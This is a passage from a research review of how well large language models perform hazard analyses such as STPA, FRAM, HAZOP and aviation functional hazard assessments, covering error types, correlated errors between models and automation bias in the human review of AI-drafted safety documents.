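Kaya and colleagues had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out stand-alone analyses using STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). FRAM models how variations in normal work can combine to cause an accident. For example, a fuel truck arrives late, the crew shortens its briefing to keep its departure slot, and the controller then changes the runway. Each event is common, but together they could leave the crew with take-off speeds for the wrong runway.

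Both models failed to apply systems thinking, which is the purpose of the two methods, and failed to follow up on their own earlier answers. The second failure is serious in STPA because every unsafe control action has to lead to a hazard listed in an earlier step, such as "the aircraft leaves the runway". A model that doesn't refer back to its list can write unsafe control actions that each look sensible but don't form an analysis. ChatGPT gave more comprehensive answers than Gemini and kept to the requested format better, but it had the same problem.

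People can supply some of the missing continuity. In the exploratory study *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton guided the same two chatbots through examples from healthcare and from aviation, where they looked at runway incursions. They were more optimistic about what LLMs could add to an analyst's work. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) varied the human's role in STPA and also warned that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention.

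LLMs can also confuse one method with another. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a presentation from an MIT safety group, reports that ChatGPT seemed to give 20-year-old papers as much weight as recent ones, even though the user had uploaded the current handbook. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, experts reviewed an LLM's analysis of human reliability in nuclear power and found that the LLM had mixed concepts from different methods, left out required steps and done poorly at identifying human failures.

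People learning STPA make mistakes too. According to *Using ChatGPT for STPA*, there is usually a reason for a learner's mistake, and a good facilitator can ask what the person was thinking and clear up the misunderstanding. This can prevent the next ten mistakes of the same kind, whereas correcting one line of an LLM's output may fix only that line.

An LLM could easily confuse the two editions of ARP4761 when drafting a functional hazard assessment. It was probably trained on far more text about the 1996 edition than about ARP4761A, so it might merge the aircraft-level and system-level assessments that the new edition separates.

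### The steps that models do well and badly

Models do best when the answer is already in the material they receive. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, an LLM read diagrams of car systems and classified the components. In *From Documents to Database* (2025), a small language model listed the places where 12 types of industrial equipment can fail, and the researchers compared its lists with FMEAs that experts had written. The results get worse when the model has to work out what would happen, and worse again when it has to judge how much that matters:

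| Step | Test | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting signals and classifying components from a diagram | *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* | 92% accuracy |
| Listing where equipment can fail, with the full source document | *From Documents to Database* | Precision 99%, recall 84% |
| Naming the people at risk | *SAFARI*, with solved examples | 0.96 to 1.00 out of 1 |
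| Describing the chain of events | *SAFARI* | At most 0.20 out of 1 |
| Writing HAZOP scenarios from a diagram | Lee and colleagues | 19% to 37% valid |
| Assigning the risk level | *SAFARI* | Macro-F1 of at most 0.26 |

The scores use different scales, so the table supports only this rough ordering. A recall of 84% means that the model missed about one location in six even when it had the whole document, and the FMEA would then omit every failure that could start at a missed location. The model missed more locations when it had only a few passages. Without any documents, its precision was far lower, which suggests that general engineering knowledge is a poor substitute for the design data.

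LLMs are also reasonably good at producing ideas. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* describes a survey in which product safety professionals judged ChatGPT's work on six consumer products. ChatGPT generally did better at brainstorming failure modes and ways to reduce risk than at other tasks, where some of its results contained errors and inconsistencies. Similarly, in the Cranfield team's experience, people using ChatGPT in hazard meetings liked it as a source of suggestions.

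### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Diemert and Weber ran one of the first tests in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023). They described a water heater to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and asked it 78 questions, such as whether switching on the heater too early could make the water dangerously hot. The two researchers, both experienced in STPA, classified every word of the answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

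Of the 78 answers, 64% contained something useful and 59% contained something incorrect. As the researchers added valves and a heat exchanger, the share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest version to 17% and then 36%. In one answer, ChatGPT stated that the inflow valve did not affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank, although cold water flowing in would cool it.

Diemert and Weber still found the tool worthwhile. Even a wrong explanation made them think harder about the heater and sometimes led them to an insight that was not in the answer. Their word counts did not measure this benefit. However, they chose every question themselves, so ChatGPT only had to assess possible hazards they had already thought of.

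A current model would very likely know that cold water cools a tank, but how far the overall gap has closed is much harder to judge, because none of these studies repeated an earlier test with a newer model. The 2023 result (59% of answers had an error) and the 2026 result (a macro-F1 of 0.261) don't show a trend, since they come from different tasks and use different measures.

In *SAFARI*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.200 for the chain of events and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.197. On the ASIL, DeepSeek's Flash model scored 0.259 and its Pro model scored 0.208. If general ability were the main limit, the larger models should have had a clearer lead. Perhaps the models mainly lack knowledge of how engineers apply the rating scale in practice, such as what distance they regard as safe. Models released since then might do better, but these results are a reason not to assume they will.

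AI systems can produce more than they used to. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), AI agents designed an ammonia plant and wrote a HAZOP for it with 67 deviations, 72 scenarios and 46 recommended actions. They also rated initial risk 104 times, with 59 ratings of high or very high. No HAZOP team had met to review any of it, and the files correctly mark every entry as "proposed". Until a team reviews the study, nobody knows whether its share of valid scenarios is nearer 20% or 90%, even though a study of that size looks finished.

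### Weak points in the evidence

Most of the samples are small. Lee and colleagues used one plant diagram, and Diemert and Weber used three versions of one water heater. In the wheel-brake test, the judges accepted 39 of 50 UCAs. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%, and even that range applies only to the same model, prompt and brakes. *SAFARI* has 3,000 cases, but they are all variations on one malfunction, and the paper acknowledges that they may not represent other kinds of failure.

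Familiarity may also have raised scores for systems other than the handbook's wheel brakes. Diemert and Weber deliberately chose a system described in everyday words such as "tank" and "valve", which had probably appeared many times in ChatGPT's training data, and they thought specialist terms might lead to worse answers. The *SAFARI* cases come from industrial projects, so they are less likely to have been in the models' training data, which makes the low scores more credible. However, the researchers have now put the data online, so a future model that scores well may have learned the answers in training.

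Using an expert list as the reference set creates another problem, because experts miss hazards too. Suppose a system has 50 real hazards and the experts list 40 of them. A model also lists 40 items, of which 30 match the experts' list, 5 are real hazards that the experts missed, and 5 are wrong. Scored against the experts' list, the model's precision and recall are both 30/40, or 75%. Its true precision is 35/40, or 88%, and its true recall is 35/50, or 70%. The comparison counts the model's five most valuable items, the hazards the experts missed, as errors, and it overstates the share of real hazards the model found.

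Experts don't always agree on ratings either. The *SAFARI* engineers who agreed about 90% of the time were reviewing existing answers, and people often accept an answer that looks reasonable. They would probably have agreed less if each had started with a blank form. Some of the models' apparent errors on controllability may therefore be differences of opinion that could also arise between two engineers. Such differences can hardly explain why the models labelled 39% of the highest-risk cases as QM.

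Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that safety engineering is poorly suited to the benchmark-driven testing that has helped AI progress quickly in other fields. *SAFARI* illustrates part of the difficulty. The researchers specified the malfunction in advance, which gave them thousands of comparable cases with clear answers but removed the open-ended search for hazards. A test that included this search would need a list of hazards that experts could defend as nearly complete.

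### What carries over to aviation

None of these tests compares an LLM's draft with an expert FHA of an aircraft. The kinds of error they found probably apply to aircraft FHAs better than the error rates do, because the rates depend heavily on the documents, the prompt and the scoring.

Missing context is one weakness that very likely carries over from cars to aircraft. An aircraft's brakes matter in different ways on a dry runway, on a wet one and during a rejected take-off, just as unwanted acceleration in a car matters more on a slippery road. *A Call for Functional Hazard Assessment*, a paper in NASA's collection, argues that new aviation technologies need an approach that considers how systems interact with each other and with their surroundings, including weather and airspace. An LLM that leaves out the surroundings would be weak in an area that, according to the paper, needs more attention.

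The ASIL scores don't carry over directly to aviation, because they depend partly on exposure, which an FHA does not rate. The closest comparison is the severity score in *SAFARI*, where the best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.514 and the simple rules reached 0.444. The models would probably score lower in aviation, where the severity class includes the crew's extra workload and whether they can still be relied on to cope. In a car analysis, severity covers only injuries, and a separate rating covers what the driver can do about the situation.

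An aviation analyst has to judge controllability as part of the severity class, and the models' controllability judgements were among their worst results. Boeing's engineers misjudged controllability with MCAS, and an LLM that found their assumption about pilots in the design documents might repeat it. Airline pilots are also much better trained than most drivers and have more procedures to follow, so a model that had learned how people respond from car analyses would need new evidence about flight crews.

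The HAZOP results are probably most relevant to aircraft systems that resemble a small process plant, such as fuel, hydraulics and cabin air (the system GPT-4 misread in the York study). These systems have pipes, valves and pumps, and engineers draw them in similar diagrams. The results are less relevant to flight-control software, where dangerous cases often arise from a requirement that made sense when someone wrote it.

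Aviation cybersecurity offers a direct comparison, although it concerns deliberate attacks, not failures. *Comparative analysis of human and independent large language model (LLM) perspectives* (Course, Coss and colleagues, 2026) compared the top ten cybersecurity issues according to LLMs with those of four experts. The LLMs covered the broad categories but put more emphasis on risks common to all computer networks. The experts prioritised the connections between systems, interference with safety-critical navigation, and aircraft's trusted links to suppliers and cloud services. Four experts are too few to settle the ranking, but an assessor who had seen only the LLMs' lists could have found every entry reasonable without realising that the risks most specific to aircraft deserved a higher place.

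## How errors pass from the tool into the assessment

A tool's error rate treats all its errors alike, but they have very different effects on an assessment. Some are obvious to anyone who reads the draft, and others are almost impossible to see. Here are six kinds of error, using an aircraft's wheel brakes as the example:

| Error | Example | Effect on the assessment | Could a reader notice it? |
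|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard left out | No entry for loss of braking without a warning | Nobody sets a target for it or analyses the warning | Not from the draft alone |
| Hazard invented | A fluid leak, on an aircraft with electric brakes | Engineers spend time rejecting it, or add a needless safeguard | Usually, if they know the design |
| Wrong severity class | Total loss with a warning rated major instead of hazardous | A looser target and a lower assurance level | Yes, but the class may look reasonable |
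| Wrong cause | A faulty lamp listed as the reason for a missing warning, when the real cause is a shared power supply | Designers improve the wrong part | Only by checking the drawings |
| Constraint too vague to test | "The brakes shall respond adequately" | Nobody can write a test for it | Yes, from the wording |
| Standard that does not exist | An invented document number given as the source of a limit | The limit has no basis | Yes, by looking it up |

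A word search will find most vague constraints, but a clearly worded constraint can still fail to match what the engineers intended. *SAFARI* scores how well a model's safety goal, the top-level requirement for a hazard, preserves that intent, and no model averaged above 0.56 out of 1.

Invented standards are also easy to detect, and Tetteh and colleagues instruct their LLM to tag every standard it cites as needing verification. A real standard from the wrong industry is more likely to go unnoticed. For example, an LLM that rated aircraft brakes by the car industry's rules could lower the rating because the dangerous situation is rare, which an FHA does not allow.

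An engineer can check the arithmetic carefully and still miss a wrong cause. Suppose one power supply feeds both the brakes and their warning, and fails once in 10⁸ hours. Total loss of braking can still meet its target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. But the crew would lose the brakes without warning at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target for a catastrophic condition. The rules also forbid a single failure from causing such a condition. If a draft lists only a failed warning lamp as the cause of the lost warning, the calculation would treat the two losses as independent and give an acceptable 10⁻⁹. An engineer would have to look at the wiring diagram to find the mistake.

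### Omissions and inventions

A reviewer can see an invented hazard in the draft and reject it. If there are 30 and each takes ten minutes to reject, the team loses five hours. The harm is greater if the team believes one and adds an interlock to prevent it, because the interlock can itself fail or block a command the crew needs. Even then, the entry stays in the document, where a later reviewer can question it.

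A reader can notice an omitted hazard only by thinking of it independently, and a long, tidy draft gives little reason to try. A team can estimate a tool's precision by counting the entries the team rejects, but to estimate recall it needs a separate list of hazards. A tool that misses many hazards can therefore seem better in daily use than one that invents many.

Using an LLM to look for gaps presents a similar difficulty. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether a model can name what is missing when given a document and a copy with parts deleted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models scored between 86% and 99.5% at finding insertions, but that their scores dropped by an average of 56.9% for deletions. One proposed explanation is that an LLM uses a mechanism called attention to relate one part of a text to another, and a gap contains nothing to relate to. Models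 do better when a placeholder marks where text was removed.

The slots in Constitutional Meta-STPA probably help for much the same reason, at least for the actions on the list. Newer models may do better on the test, but *AbsenceBench* cautions that solving it would not prove a model can handle subtler omissions. The models it tested could compare the copy with the original document, whereas a hazard analyst has no complete original.

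Clinical notes are a closer parallel, because a note can read well even when a fact is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI judges were poor at noticing such omissions. It cites a separate study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors, so the weakness may be more typical of machines than of reviewing in general.

### A severity class one step too low

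An LLM could easily rate a total loss of braking with a warning to the crew as major instead of hazardous, on the grounds that the crew can divert and will face only extra work and perhaps some injuries. That assumes a long enough runway is within reach and everything else works.

The probability target then changes from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which is 100 times looser. Over the 60 million hours that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft might fly, the correct target allows about 6 total losses of braking and the wrong one allows about 600. Suppose the aircraft has two independent brake circuits and loses braking only if both fail in the same hour. Each circuit could then fail no more than about once in 3,200 hours under the correct target, but about once in 320 hours under the wrong one. A manufacturer might still build better brakes for other reasons, but the safety assessment would no longer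 require them.

The assurance level also drops from B to C, which reduces the checking of the brake software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, level C tests have to run every statement in the program, and level B tests also have to make every decision come out both ways. For example, one test with a skidding wheel runs all of the instruction "if the wheel is skidding, release the pressure", which is enough for level C. Level B also requires a test with a wheel that isn't skidding, which could reveal that the software never sets the correct pressure in that case. Sensible developers would probably test both cases anyway, but at level C they don't have to prove it. Level B also requires someone other than the developer to carry out more of the checks.

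Another entry on the list may expose the wrong severity class. Loss of braking without a warning still has a target of 10⁻⁹. If the brakes fail at 10⁻⁵ and the warning is missing in one case out of a hundred, the result is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷, which is 100 times too high. The engineers would then have to improve the brakes or the warning, and might well ask why the brakes had such a loose target. If the tool has also left out loss of braking without a warning, they would not do this calculation and could miss the error.

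### Where the errors come from

Tools that learn from voluntary incident reports inherit the gaps in those reports, which affect everyday faults as well as catastrophes. Suppose an airline has 200 cases of weak braking in a year and 200 cases in which a brake warning should have appeared but didn't. Crews feel weak braking and report 100 of the cases. Hardly anyone notices a missing warning, so mechanics find and report only five. Weak braking then appears twenty times as often in the database, although the two problems are equally common. Ten years of reports would show the same ratio, so collecting more reports of the same kind would not correct it.

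A model trained on such data may give too much weight to what is common in it. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, lists this among the ways AI can fail, along with inputs outside the training data. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) is mainly about AI inside safety equipment, but both problems also apply to AI that analyses such equipment.

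New designs make both false hazards and omissions worse. If a manufacturer replaces hydraulic brakes with electric ones, an LLM trained on far more text about hydraulic brakes may list leaking fluid and omit the risk that a flat battery could release the parking brake. The engineers will easily recognize the leak as a mistake and delete it. Doing so might even make them more confident in the rest of the list, although the same shortage of training text about electric brakes also caused the omission.

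An incomplete system description can cause a model to miss hazards, even if its training covered the technology. Tetteh and colleagues gave their tool a 66-word description of itself that mentioned its log of requests but left out the step that compares several models. The analysis covered hazards of the log but missed the one in the comparison step. An aircraft maker's first description of a system may be just as short, because a functional hazard assessment starts before the design is settled.

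Answers also vary between runs, because an LLM normally picks each word partly at random. Users can turn the randomness down, but the output can still vary. In three runs with the randomness set to zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 128 UCAs every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 253 with a standard deviation of 17.

The variation can be much larger when a model looks for errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Three rounds of review by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 56, 37 and 29 of them. The exact counts are uncertain because a program matched the findings to the planted errors and Song did not check the matches by hand. Such variation makes it hard for a hazard analyst to tell why a hazard disappears from the list after a redesign. The new design may have removed it, or the model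 may not have mentioned it this time.

### Why a second model helps less than it seems

An obvious remedy is to ask another company's model for its own list. How much this helps depends on whether the two models miss the same hazards. If each misses a share m and their misses have a correlation of φ, the share that both miss is:

m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

Suppose there are 50 real hazards and each model misses 10, so m is 0.2. If the misses are independent, φ is 0 and only 2 hazards remain unfound. If φ is 0.56, between 6 and 7 remain.

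That value of φ comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which three recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) chose the better of two answers to the same question. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By one standard formula, the three models together gave as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the votes of nine models from seven families were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes.

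Shared training text is a likely reason that models make the same errors, although these studies give firmer evidence of the overlap than of its cause. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Buying the two best models may therefore be a poor way to get independent opinions. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing strong models with weaker ones, but on one of the two datasets the mixture's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models.

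Human judgement may add more variety than a second model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. Forecasting differs greatly from hazard analysis, and safety engineers who trained together may also think alike. Still, these figures are some reason to involve a second person before a second model.

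Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 1,586 decisions from cancer-treatment guidelines. For 35.7% of the decisions, no model gave the correct answer. These failures were concentrated in cases where the model had to choose which part of the guidelines applied before reasoning within it. Another LLM helped to write the questions and answers, so some of the failures may reflect faults in the test. If the result holds for hazard analysis, adding models would help least with the early choices, such as which functions an aircraft has.

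In *N-version programming*, an earlier attempt to get reliability from independence, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. In 1986, Knight and Leveson (who later developed STPA) had 27 people write a missile-defence program and found that their versions often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs drew a circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. Using different AI tools and programming languages did not prevent this shared mistake.

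Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, because it removes a mistake that only one program makes. But the worst groups failed 419 times, because voting doesn't remove a mistake that two of the programs share.

When several models each produce a hazard list, it makes more sense to keep every hazard that any model proposes, and accept the extra work of rejecting the bad ones, than to keep only those that most models list. Voting would discard the unusual hazards, which are the main reason to ask a second model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model.

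Song tested this kind of pooling. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by the first model found 64. The mixed pair did only slightly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and the difference was not statistically significant, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the cases of missing functionality, and the first model found 48% and 19%. A second model therefore seems least useful for finding omissions, which are the hardest errors to see.

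None of these studies compared lists of hazards, and most used questions with fixed answers. Listing hazards is more open-ended, which could leave more room for models to differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models converged on similar ideas even in open-ended answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that part of this effect comes from the measure, which counted between 20% and 32% of answers that expressed different ideas as similar simply because they responded to the same prompt. They left open how alike the models really are, but found that changing the prompt made the answers more varied. An analyst could try something similar by asking one model for software hazards and another for maintenance hazards.

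### Looking for documented harm

The published work on AI hazard analysis describes no aviation case in which an unvalidated analysis contributed to an accident or injury. This is weak evidence of safety, because most of that work tests tools in trials rather than investigating accidents. The 737 MAX crashes show that a severity class based on a bad assumption can contribute to a disaster, but human analysts made that mistake.

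A case involving AI would be hard to detect, partly because the consequences could take years to appear. LLMs have been drafting hazard analyses for only a few years, a new aircraft takes years to certify, and the failure may not happen until years after that. Suppose a wrong severity class leads to brakes that fail completely once in a million flight hours, ten times as often as they should. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have one such failure about every seven years. A single failure would not prove that the rate was too high, and the crew might stop safely anyway.

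If an accident happened, investigators would find a hazard missing from a document that engineers had reviewed and signed. The document might not show which entries an LLM had drafted, and the manufacturer might not have kept the prompts or the first draft. Even with those records, investigators would have to judge whether the engineers would have thought of the hazard without the tool. They could not tell from the omission alone, because human teams also miss hazards.

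Operations could produce evidence sooner, because an airline can act on an AI-sorted list within weeks. But if the tool misses a pattern and an accident follows, the airline may conclude only that nobody had spotted the danger. To find out whether the tool had missed it, the airline would need to have kept the tool's output from before the accident, and to check whether the relevant reports were in the data.

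## What human review catches and misses

The usual assurance about an AI-written hazard list is that an expert checks it before anyone relies on it. The FAA gives this assurance about its own tools and has experts sample the results. Finding hazards that are missing from a draft is a different task from judging its entries. The reviewer has to put the draft aside and work through the functions, components and phases of flight again, which is much of the work the tool was supposed to save.

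### How many hazards both miss

The number of hazards that neither the tool nor the reviewer finds is:

N × m × r

Here N is the number of real hazards, m is the share the tool misses, and r is the share of those missed hazards that the reviewer also misses. In the earlier example, a model misses 10 of 50 hazards. An independent reviewer who misses 20% of those 10 leaves 2 unidentified, as would an independent second model. A reviewer who follows the draft and misses 60% leaves 6. The two reviewers could be equally good at listing hazards from a blank page.

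Even the second reviewer does better with the tool, because someone who misses 20% of the 50 hazards when working alone leaves 10 unidentified. A weaker tool could reverse this. If it missed 20 of the 50 hazards (40%) and the reviewer missed 60% of those 20, 12 would remain unidentified. The tool reduces omissions only if m × r is smaller than the share the reviewer would miss alone. This calculation assumes that the reviewer keeps every real hazard in the draft. In the first example, wrongly deleting 5% of the tool's 40 correct entries would add 2 omissions.

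Assuming full independence is also optimistic, because some hazards are hard for both analysts and LLMs to identify. Qi and colleagues sort risks into four groups, according to whether the analysts know of them and whether the LLM can identify them. Review can recover a hazard that only one of them can identify, but not one that neither can, such as an unfamiliar failure of a new type of battery.

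### Automation bias in cockpit experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated answer, or to stop looking when the automation reports nothing. Psychologists studied it in simulated cockpits long before LLMs existed, and they distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not point it out, as when a reviewer overlooks a hazard missing from an AI draft. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the automation despite evidence against it, as when a reviewer accepts a wrong severity class.

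*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Over the eight flights, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that it could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always right.

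Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. That 3% may understate how often unaided students miss events, since they responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 ordinary events. The six may have been unusually easy to notice, and Skitka counted any response to them, even a wrong one, as noticing. The difference between the groups is still very large.

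The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. An organisation that measured only total performance would rightly conclude that the aid was useful, and might never notice that people had become much worse at catching what it missed. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. So telling reviewers that an LLM makes mistakes, which most of them already know, may not do much to make them look for its omissions.

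Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator trial, possibly the same one, with displays like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots that an engine fire has five other indicators. Nearly all the pilots still shut down an engine when the computer falsely indicated a fire.

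These percentages don't carry over to hazard analysis. A reviewer has hours or days, doesn't have to steer at the same time, and can ask a colleague, all of which should reduce commission errors. But a pilot can check a fire message by glancing at another instrument, while a reviewer may have to find and read a wiring diagram, and no instrument shows that a hazard is missing from the analysis. The experiments are good evidence that experts rely too much on automation even when they know it is fallible, but weaker evidence of how often a safety engineer would do so. The problem also occurs outside cockpits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths to over-reliance on AI and autonomous systems.

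### Training, teamwork and accountability

Adding a second person may not help catch what the automation misses. *Automation bias and errors* (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation didn't report. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong instructions from the automation) but not omission errors (missing events it didn't report). This may be because a trained person can decide to check each instruction, but no instruction appears when the automation misses something.

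Mosier and colleagues also found that telling pilots they would be accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. An airline therefore can't assume that requiring a signature will make reviewers more careful.

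Some pilots also "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer might similarly recall checking that the brakes and their warning had separate power supplies, when they had only read it in the draft and found it plausible. Notes written during the review that give the number of the drawing checked are better evidence than the reviewer's memory.

### Anchoring on a draft rating

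Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or judgement one sees. It matters most for severity classes, where the neighbouring class often seems defensible. Suppose a draft rates total loss of braking, with a warning to the crew, as "major", which is one class too low. A reviewer who only has to decide whether that rating is reasonable can easily think of a crew that stops safely. If the reviewer had to choose a class without seeing the draft's rating, they would have to consider the worst credible outcome and would be more likely to choose "hazardous".

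A tool could reduce anchoring by hiding its rating until the reviewer has entered one. If reviewers need three minutes to rate each failure condition, 80 would take four hours, and they could then concentrate on the entries where their ratings differ from the tool's. Hiding the ratings would not help them find missing failure conditions, because they would still be working from the tool's list.

### Three ways of working with ChatGPT

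Reviewers can also correct the tool while it works. Qi and colleagues (2023, published in a journal in 2025) compared three ways of dividing STPA work between people and ChatGPT. They applied each to a car's automatic emergency brakes and to a system that adjusts electricity demand, then compared the results with other experts' published analyses of both systems.

In the first arrangement, the experts named the system and the method, and ChatGPT did the whole analysis in one go. In the second, they sent a prompt for each step but didn't question the answers. In the third, they studied each answer and added their own knowledge to write the next question. The second and third both took five or six exchanges, but the experts did much more work between exchanges in the third.

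The single request missed some of the published unsafe control actions (UCAs) but also produced some that the published analyses lacked. Both step-by-step arrangements found all the published UCAs and more, and the one in which experts studied every answer found the most. Qi and colleagues rated that arrangement "comprehensive" for hazards and causes, but they also rated it high for time and difficulty and the highest for the expert skill it required. They based the time ratings on the number of exchanges and the work involved in each.

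The study concludes that people and ChatGPT together may outperform experts alone, but it can't establish this because it had no group of experts spend the same extra effort without ChatGPT. The published analyses were also easy to improve on. The car analysis, for example, listed four UCAs for the brake command, including "Braking too long or too short causes a hazard." Anyone who spent several more rounds on the system would probably have found more. The results better support the conclusion that the single request, which saves the most time, misses hazards that experts had found.

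Another of their results shows that a draft can become easier to review but less complete. They asked ChatGPT about 38 control actions in the electricity system, using three kinds of prompt for each. A prompt that spelled out the parts of a UCA raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over a plain question, but it produced 1.5 fewer correct UCAs per control action than a general prompt asking ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. A reviewer would find fewer mistakes in the shorter list and might well prefer it.

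The study covered two systems and one version of ChatGPT, and it stopped at the UCAs. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, raise a more basic objection, which also applies to Diemert and Weber's water-heater test. If a person keeps guiding an LLM, it may eventually produce the text the person wants, and the result is then weak evidence of what the LLM can do. This matters a great deal if a company later gives the job to someone with less knowledge and expects the same result, but less if it plans to keep an expert involved throughout.

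### When the reviewer already knows the answer

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small, unintended cues from the people around him. In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) asks whether ChatGPT's success in risk analysis might have a similar explanation, and concludes that expert oversight can deal with the problem. The study's design makes that conclusion less certain than the paper suggests.

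Iyenghar used ChatGPT to analyse four machines and compared the results with worked examples from IFA, a German occupational-safety institute. Each example gives a required performance level, which sets how reliable a safeguard must be, from a (least demanding) to e (most demanding). Experts reviewed the first answers and sent a follow-up prompt about specific safeguards. The procedure was to repeat this until the output matched the published level, and agreement reached 100% for all four machines.

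That figure follows from the procedure, because the experts knew the correct answer and kept prompting ChatGPT until it gave that answer. Their first prompts also contained much of what ChatGPT was supposed to find. For a motorised gate, they asked for all hazards, then told ChatGPT to focus on crushing and shearing as the gate closed, the two hazards in the published example. They also suggested pressure-sensitive edges, the published safeguard. The result shows that ChatGPT can elaborate on a hazard someone has named, but it is little evidence of whether ChatGPT would have identified these hazards on its own.

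The ratings before the experts' final corrections are more informative. These are the main ones:

| Machine and hazard or safeguard | Published level | First answer | After the follow-up prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorised gate: crushing | c | d | c |
| Driverless transport vehicle: hitting a worker | d | d | c |
| Weaving machine: crushed fingers | d | d | d |
| Printing press: speed limit with the guard open | d | d | c |

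The follow-up prompts led ChatGPT to lower three ratings by one level each. This corrected the gate's rating but made two correct ratings wrong. The prompts contained a list of safeguards and a question about how they affected the required level, which may have suggested to ChatGPT that the level should fall. If so, the same suggestion caused both the correction and the two errors.

Iyenghar reports that the experts corrected the transport vehicle's rating and advises against follow-up prompts when the first rating is already right. In a real analysis there is no published answer, so the reviewer can't tell which ratings to leave alone. Analyzing the vehicle with ChatGPT took about 35 minutes instead of 90, which is fair evidence that it saves time, although the experts who judged the results were Iyenghar's colleagues at a safety consultancy. The study doesn't measure how many errors those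 experts would have caught without an answer to compare with.

### Ways of organising the review

Reviewers can be required to think about hazards before they read the draft. The table below continues the example of 50 hazards, of which the tool misses 10. The figures are based on the assumptions that a person working without the draft misses 20% of the hazards, and that a person reading the draft misses 60% of those the tool missed.

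| Arrangement | Hazards left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads the draft | 6 | The reading time |
| The team lists hazards first, then sees the draft | 2 | A full human analysis, plus the comparison |
| The AI challenges a finished human list | 2 if the team accepts every valid suggestion, 6 if it rejects half | A full human analysis, plus the time to reject bad suggestions |
| Two reviewers read the draft separately | Between 3.6 and 6 | Twice the reading time |
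| One reviewer reads the draft and records a reason for each rejection | 6 | A few minutes per rejected entry |

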